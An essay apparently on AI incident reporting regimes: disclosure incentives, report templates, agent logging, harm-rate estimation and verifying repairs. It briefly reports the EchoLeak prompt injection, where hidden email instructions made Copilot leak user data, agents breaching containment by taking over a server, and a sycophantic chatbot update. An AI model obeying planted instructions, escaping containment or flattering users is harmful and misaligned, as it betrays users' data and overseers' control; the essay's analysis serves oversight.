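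Companies have a reason to write this way. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research which found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. They also cite a precedent from cybersecurity, where companies that warned of cyber risks used to be more likely to suffer breaches later, so investors could learn from the warnings. After the SEC issued guidance on the subject in 2011, companies began to include such warnings whatever their actual exposure, and the link between warnings and later breaches weakened.

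*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding AI risks to existing filings, and points to the SEC's 2023 rule that companies must report material cyber events within four days. An AI version of that rule would produce reports of particular incidents instead of general warnings, but it would apply only to incidents that matter to investors and only to companies that file with the SEC. No such company was involved in 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents, and neither Clearview AI nor the police who arrested Angela Lipps would have had to file anything.

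### Why organisations stay silent

There appears to be no sound survey of organisations that have not disclosed their AI incidents. Security companies publish surveys on the subject, but they also sell products to people worried by the results. The evidence on why organisations don't disclose incidents is therefore indirect, and most of it is about medicine.

The simplest reason an incident goes unreported is that nobody noticed it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI didn't know for about seven weeks that there was anything to report. In medicine, a scan reader that misses a small tumour produces no error message, and the patient may not fall ill for two years. Babic and colleagues also imagine a triage tool that works so badly that doctors ignore it and have no reason to tell the manufacturer, so the product appears trouble-free. No database of reports can show how often problems go unnoticed,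 but this may well account for more missing AI incidents than all the other reasons together.

People may also notice the harm without connecting it to a device. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* gives this as one reason for poor reporting of device problems, along with not knowing how to report and a common culture of not reporting. The connection is harder to see with AI. If a doctor follows a wrong recommendation, the patient's notes will probably record the doctor's decision and may not mention the software.

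Some incidents go unreported because the rules don't require a report. US hospitals need not report device malfunctions, and listed companies need not report immaterial incidents. These omissions aren't under-reporting in the legal sense, though they leave regulators just as uninformed. Some organisations may also be unsure what they must report, but the medical figures give only limited support to this explanation, since manufacturers face an unusually detailed rule and still send hundreds of thousands of reports late.

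Fear of liability is the explanation commentators mention most, but it has the least direct evidence. The Cruise case is the clearest example, because the company admitted that it meant to influence an investigation. Philips's delay is harder to interpret, since thousands of unreported complaints could result from concealment, a badly run complaints department or a narrow reading of the rules. Lawyers' caution affects what companies write, but the medical studies and the study of filings can't show whether it often stops companies from reporting at all, because none of them could draw on companies' internal discussions.

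### Penalties, simple triggers and automatic records

Nobody has run a good test of whether penalties make companies report more. The *BMJ* analysis argues that they would and recommends warning letters and further enforcement, according to MedTech Dive. Otherwise, it argues, companies may conclude that the FDA tolerates lateness. Enforcement would be practical because three manufacturers account for more than half of the late reports.

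However, Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. Those scientists mainly helped review new devices, but an agency short of AI expertise will also struggle to judge whether a report about a faulty algorithm is complete.

Penalties work only against failures that someone can discover. NHTSA could penalise Cruise because there was a video of the crash and a victim in hospital. An employer whose hiring tool rejects qualified women is much less likely to be caught, so even a large fine is a weak deterrent.

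A simple trigger makes missing reports easier to discover. It is clear whether an airbag went off, and police, insurers and hospitals will often have their own records of the crash. Other AI products could have similar triggers. For example, a police force might have to report every arrest that followed a face-search match and ended without charges or with charges dropped. Lipps's case would have met that test without anyone deciding whether Clearview AI, the officers or a judge was most at fault. The rule would also cover cases where the match was correct and prosecutors dropped the charges for other reasons, so someone would have to sort through the reports.

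Simple reporting triggers work best for sudden, visible events. They would do little to catch a device that wrongly tells 100 patients they each have an 80% chance of disease, because no single patient's outcome would distinguish it from an accurate device.

Detecting such failures requires automatic records and someone to analyse them. An editorial accompanying the *BMJ* analysis argues for "active surveillance", which means searching data from routine care for problems instead of waiting for reports. A hospital could compare an AI tool's predictions with patients' later diagnoses every month. It would find the inaccurate probabilities even if no doctor had complained, and it would know how many patients the tool had assessed. It could also check whether the tool is less accurate for women or patients of a particular ethnic group.

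This approach costs money, needs access to private medical records, and depends on outcomes that may take years to appear. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the hospital will learn the result. Tesla's cars collected crash data automatically, but the company's reports still arrived months late. A regulator could reduce the risk of late or missing reports by having cars send it data on the most serious events as soon as they record them, with the company adding its explanation afterwards. Carmakers would reasonably object that raw data can be wrong or misleading, but the regulator could discard false alarms.

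## Whether reports lead to knowledge and repairs

A regulator might learn little even if every operator reported on time. About a third of the medical reports in the 2024 review contained too little information to tell whether AI had played any part. A useful report establishes when the event happened, which system was involved, what caused it and whom it harmed. It must also describe what the operator changed so that others can check the repair.

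### What belongs in a report

There are three main proposals for what a report should contain. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025) is a template for providers of high-risk systems. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, sets out 29 criteria that suit anyone from a ministry to an injured person. Dixon and Frase list the components of CSET's proposed mandatory reports.

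| | European Commission | Perset and colleagues | Dixon and Frase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Dates of the incident, its detection, the provider's awareness that it was reportable, and the report | Date of first known occurrence (optional) | Start date, end date and duration |
| System identity | Name, model, software version, EU database number | Name and version (optional) | Documents describing the system, model and data |
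| Cause | What went wrong; root causes in the final report | The AI's connection to the incident; role of the model or training data (optional) | Technical factors and other factors, recorded separately |
| Impact | Type of harm, estimated number of users affected | Type and severity of harm; numbers (optional) | Type, severity, frequency, number of people exposed |
| Response | Remedial actions, review of the risk assessment | Actions taken (optional) | Mitigation, shutdown or other response |

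The dates are the best feature of the Commission's template because an authority could use them to distinguish weak monitoring from slow legal review. Suppose a credit-scoring fault begins on 1 March. The provider detects it on 20 April, realises on 10 May that it is reportable, and files on 20 May. The authority could see that the provider took 50 days to notice the fault, 20 to decide it was reportable and 10 to write the report.

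The template is worse at recording who was harmed, because it has a field only for the number of users affected. The user of a hiring tool is the employer, so a provider could truthfully enter "1" after its tool had wrongly rejected 4,000 applicants. Angela Lipps wouldn't have counted either, because she wasn't a user. The template also has fields for serial and batch numbers, which suit physical devices better than chatbots, but no separate field for the general-purpose model a product is built on. If three vendors reported the same fault in one developer's model, the authority would have to spot the connection in their descriptions.

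Only seven of the OECD's criteria are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI's connection to the event, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. A short list makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in, since few patients know which software version their hospital runs. But the choice of seven is odd, because it requires supporting material, which a rejected job applicant may not have, and makes the date optional, which most victims know at least roughly. Perset and colleagues let national authorities make more of the criteria compulsory.

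Recording the cause matters because similar harms can need different repairs. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle, one linked to unexpected braking and the other to a misidentified stop sign. On a form that recorded only "collision" and "injury", they would look like the same fault. CSET's *Key Takeaways From "The Mechanisms of AI Harm"* describes six ways AI leads to harm. Some are intentional, such as misuse and harm by design, and others are unintentional, such as failures of the AI itself. Retraining may help a model that fails, but it would not have helped the girls in Almendralejo, because the app that made the fake nude pictures worked as its maker intended.

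### What agents add to the list

An agent may take hundreds of steps before anything visibly goes wrong, so a written description is rarely enough to find the cause. Ezell and colleagues would have developers and deployers report or keep three kinds of information:

- activity logs, which include the instructions the agent received, the web pages and other material it read, its written reasoning, and its actions;
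- system details, such as the exact version, the settings that control randomness in its answers, and a record of recent changes;
- tool information, which covers what each tool let the agent do, how the agent got access, and any errors the tool returned.

Much of the information needed to investigate an incident is private or commercially sensitive. One proposal is therefore for the report to contain redacted logs and basic facts about the system and its tools, while the company keeps the full records for investigators who ask for them.

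An investigator can use those records to work out where the agent went wrong. In one of Ezell and colleagues' examples, a coding assistant has to add payments to a website. It might overlook existing code, fail to understand that subscribers must be billed monthly, choose to build an insecure card form, or follow a good plan but leave out error handling. The customer may see only that payments don't work. The agent's written reasoning can help investigators tell these failures apart, but it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision.

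EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal a user's confidential data, even if the user did nothing. They reported the vulnerability and Microsoft fixed it, but the public notices don't explain why Copilot followed the instructions. Ezell and colleagues conclude that investigators would need the logs, the model's reasoning and the record of changes to judge whether the patch was adequate.

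Companies may also delete the evidence before anyone asks for it. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to keep no inputs or outputs. OpenAI took about seven weeks to learn that its model had entered Australia's Medicare statistics service, so a company that kept logs for only 30 days would have deleted the record of a similar event before learning of it. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when agents make purchases or help with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported a problem.

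Pustozerova and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether an incident report should help engineers reproduce the failure or serve as evidence in court. To reproduce a failure, an engineer mostly needs the same system version and inputs, while a court needs proof that nobody has altered the record. A company that plans only for reproducing failures may keep logs that don't satisfy a judge.

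### Why raw counts mislead

Even complete reports don't show whether a product is becoming safer. The number of reports depends on how much people use the product, how often it causes harm, and how willing people are to report that harm. To compare two years fairly, an analyst needs the harm rate:

harm rate = harm ÷ exposure

Exposure is how much people use the system in situations where the harm could occur. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about medicines:

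| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about medicines (exposure) | 1 million | 5 million |
| Dangerous answers (harm) | 100 | 250 |
| Share of dangerous answers that people report | 10% | 20% |
| Reports | 10 | 50 |
| Dangerous answers per million questions (harm rate) | 100 | 50 |

Reports have risen fivefold and the chatbot has given 150 more dangerous answers than the year before, but it is half as likely to give one. The developer can be right that its product is safer while a hospital is also right that it is seeing more patients with the problem.

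Something similar seems to have happened with self-driving cars. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 reports of crashes involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, mostly for property damage. They estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 reports per million miles to under 5.5.

The 2025 mileage is uncertain because it was extrapolated partly from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, using the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry. Using only one estimate or the other would give a 2025 rate of roughly 4.4 or 7.5, both lower than the 2024 rate. A bigger concern is that NHTSA's looser reporting rules from June 2025 may account for part of the fall.

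### Four parts, four tiers and five classes

Mengesha and colleagues' method is meant for harms with much poorer data than car crashes. It starts with a question that specifies the *subject* at risk, the *opportunity* for harm, the *risk event* that counts as harm, and the *timeframe*. In their main example, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots, and the opportunity arises when a user seeks support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a response that encourages these or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

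The answer can depend on what is counted. Counting deaths instead of bad responses would leave far fewer cases, and counting users instead of conversations would give less weight to frequent users.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available:

1. A direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as the crash reports to NHTSA.
2. A combination of partial sources, such as surveys and company statistics.
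3. A range from experts, if there are no usable figures.
4. No estimate at all, if the experts can't agree or their range covers more than a factor of 100.

Confidence in the result depends on the weaker of the two estimates. The crash reports are in the first tier, but the mileage figures came from the second, so the car result gets only medium confidence.

Finally, the analyst compares the trends in exposure and the harm rate.

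| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate rising | Escalating: act urgently | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |
| Harm rate falling | Mitigating: keep watching closely | Receding: continue the current approach |

If either trend is too uncertain, the result is Unclassifiable, as it was for AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial companies. The telecoms company Verizon recorded 117 data breaches at such companies in one year and 50 in the next. This drop isn't reliable evidence that attacks fell, because breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, most of them at companies of unknown size, and Verizon gets its data from a different mix of contributors each year. No source showed how many of the breaches involved AI.

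### Chatbots and self-harm, from 2024 to 2025

Mengesha and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database using a language model. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025. The software estimated that the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

Almost all of that total comes from two entries. One covers an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms. The other covers an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, which appears to measure exposure rather than bad responses. Six of the remaining entries describe individual people, three describe safety tests, and one is a general warning from psychologists. A chart of the database's totals would show harm rising at least five-thousandfold in a year, mostly because of how two entries were counted.

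Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimated exposure from company figures. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and about 18% were in the United States. After adding other chatbots according to their share of web traffic, they estimated about 34 million weekly US chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to every chatbot gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

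To estimate the harm, they used OpenAI's published comparisons of its models. They put the share of bad responses at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harm rate | 60% | 33% |

Exposure tripled and harm grew by about two-thirds, so the harm rate fell by nearly half. The classification is Mitigating, with medium confidence. In a simulation that varied the estimates, the classification was Mitigating 58.6% of the time, Unclassifiable 31.6% and Escalating 9.8%.

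The result depends almost entirely on OpenAI's figures. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's share of bad responses, so the harm rate is an average of those shares and had to fall once OpenAI reported that its newer models respond better. The simulation also varied harm and exposure independently, even though harm was calculated from exposure, so its 58.6% is a poor estimate of the chance that chatbots became safer.

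The totals are probably too high, since OpenAI measured its models on "challenging" conversations and most real ones may be easier. The downward trend is more believable. Even if no other company's chatbot had improved, the overall rate would still have fallen, because ChatGPT had about 60% of the market by late 2025. But the average could hide worsening harm to teenagers, who are especially likely to use companion apps such as Character.AI, whose monthly users rose from 28 million to 45 million over the same period.

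A regulator could learn from the same data that safeguards are improving and that about 1.6 million more conversations went badly. The second fact matters more for deciding how many crisis counsellors to fund.

### How companies respond to recorded harm

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined what happened after the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. The database's editors had begun tagging companies' public responses in 2023 and had tagged 163 reports about 48 incidents. Only five of those reports were official statements in which a developer or deployer came forward to acknowledge the incident. The others mostly recorded the reactions of victims and lawmakers, or a company's answers to a journalist.

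Even the official statements contained little that another company could use. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016, the company published a blog post about learning from the experience. Richards and colleagues found that such statements promised improvement without explaining what the company had learned or would do differently. In less formal responses, companies often blamed others. When a tool for predicting sepsis made many more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust it.

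They also found tentative signs, based on only a few cases, that organisations get better responses than individuals. Microsoft opened an investigation within a month of an incident that harmed another organisation, while users harmed by large technology companies mostly got brief acknowledgements unless a regulator stepped in. The database records only what reporters noticed, so a company that quietly fixed its product would appear to have done nothing.

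Detroit police changed how they use facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. They had made the changes by March 2025, four months before US Marshals arrested Lipps, yet police in Fargo announced a formal policy only after her case. The lesson from Detroit was available in a public database, but other police forces were not required to read it.

### When the failure comes back

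Other cases led to changes in the product. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic ChatGPT update within days of users' complaints. After one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responds to a collision.

A recall doesn't guarantee that the repair works. NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system in 2021 after crashes with parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them software meant to keep drivers attentive. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, partly because cars with the new software had also crashed.

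Richards and colleagues found 41 Tesla crashes in the AI Incident Database. This is troubling but doesn't prove that the same fault caused all of them, since similar crashes can have different causes and the number of Teslas on the road has grown. To find out, an investigator would need to know which software version each car was running and how far cars with that version had driven.

The Hugging Face breach is a clearer example of a failed repair. OpenAI made repairs after its agents took over an internal server, but it restarted the tests without confirming that its containment would hold, and the breach followed within a week.

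Repairs to chatbots are especially hard to verify because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model used to get a question about warfarin and ibuprofen wrong three times in ten, and after retraining it answers correctly 100 times in a row. Its true error rate could still be up to about 3%, since the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 ÷ *n* after *n* independent tests with no errors. If patients ask a million such questions a year, 3% would mean 30,000 dangerous answers. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 correct answers in a row. Software can easily run that many tests, but somebody has to make sure the questions resemble what patients ask.

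### Who checks the repair

EU law requires more than most laws do. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists timely corrective measures among the purposes of the draft guidance on Article 73. The Commission's template has fields for the provider's first corrective or preventive actions, its later remedial actions, and whether its risk assessment is still adequate. But it has no field for how the provider tested the repair or for a date to check whether the problem has returned, so a provider could describe the repair as "model retrained" and still complete the form.

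For the most capable general-purpose models, the regular updates under the Code of Practice give the authorities more chances to ask about repairs. But the final report, due within 60 days of resolution, may come too early to show whether a rare failure will recur.

California does not require a description of the repair. The OECD's form has an optional field for one, and Perset and colleagues state that they offer no guidance on corrective action. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to review whether its corrections worked, but the company does the review itself. The US guidance on control incidents calls for verifying containment before agents resume work. OpenAI needed that step in July, but the guidance is voluntary.

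GovAI wants an outside party to check that developers have made the repairs they planned. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes giving a government agency a role in amending a provider's safety procedures after an incident. This would make it harder for a company to file a report and then change nothing. But an agency that helps to write the new procedures may be reluctant to admit later that those procedures failed, so a different body should probably check the repairs.

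A workable rule could require the operator, for each fault that could seriously hurt someone, to name the change it will make, the person responsible, the date, and a test to show whether the change worked. The operator would repeat the test after six months and whenever it replaced the model. If the fault came back, the report would reopen automatically. The rule should apply only to these faults because it would take more work than sending a form.

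### How to tell whether reporting reduces harm

No study appears to show whether AI incident reporting has reduced harm. The mandatory schemes are too new to judge, and the number of reports is a poor guide because it also falls when people stop reporting.

Researchers therefore need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on reports. For the hospital chatbot, pharmacists could review a random sample of conversations every month, whether or not anyone had complained. A fall in the rate of dangerous answers after reporting began would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that reporting was responsible, because the developer might have released a better model anyway. The fall in wrong-site operations in New York may also have had causes other than reporting.

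To create a comparison group, health authorities could introduce a reporting scheme in a randomly chosen half of a group of hospitals, and in the others a year later. If dangerous answers fell faster in the hospitals that started first, the scheme would be the likely reason. This design could test changes that a hospital makes for itself, such as a new filter or a rule that a nurse must check certain answers. It would work badly for repairs to the underlying model, because the developer would send the improved model to every hospital at once.

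For those repairs, researchers could follow individual faults. For example, an auditor might find 200 faults in a model, 80 of which users had already reported. If the developer repaired the reported faults sooner than equally serious unreported ones, and fewer of them came back, the reports would probably have helped. The comparison could cover only repairs made before the audit, because the auditor would have to tell the developer about any dangerous fault immediately.

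Mengesha and colleagues think that a change of class, such as from Escalating to Mitigating, could also indicate that a policy worked. They concede that current data are too coarse to match to the dates of a particular intervention. Their method compares whole periods, so it can miss a harm that surges in March and disappears by June, the pattern that a quick report and a good repair would produce. Monthly figures on use and failures would solve much of this problem, and large developers already have the usage figures.
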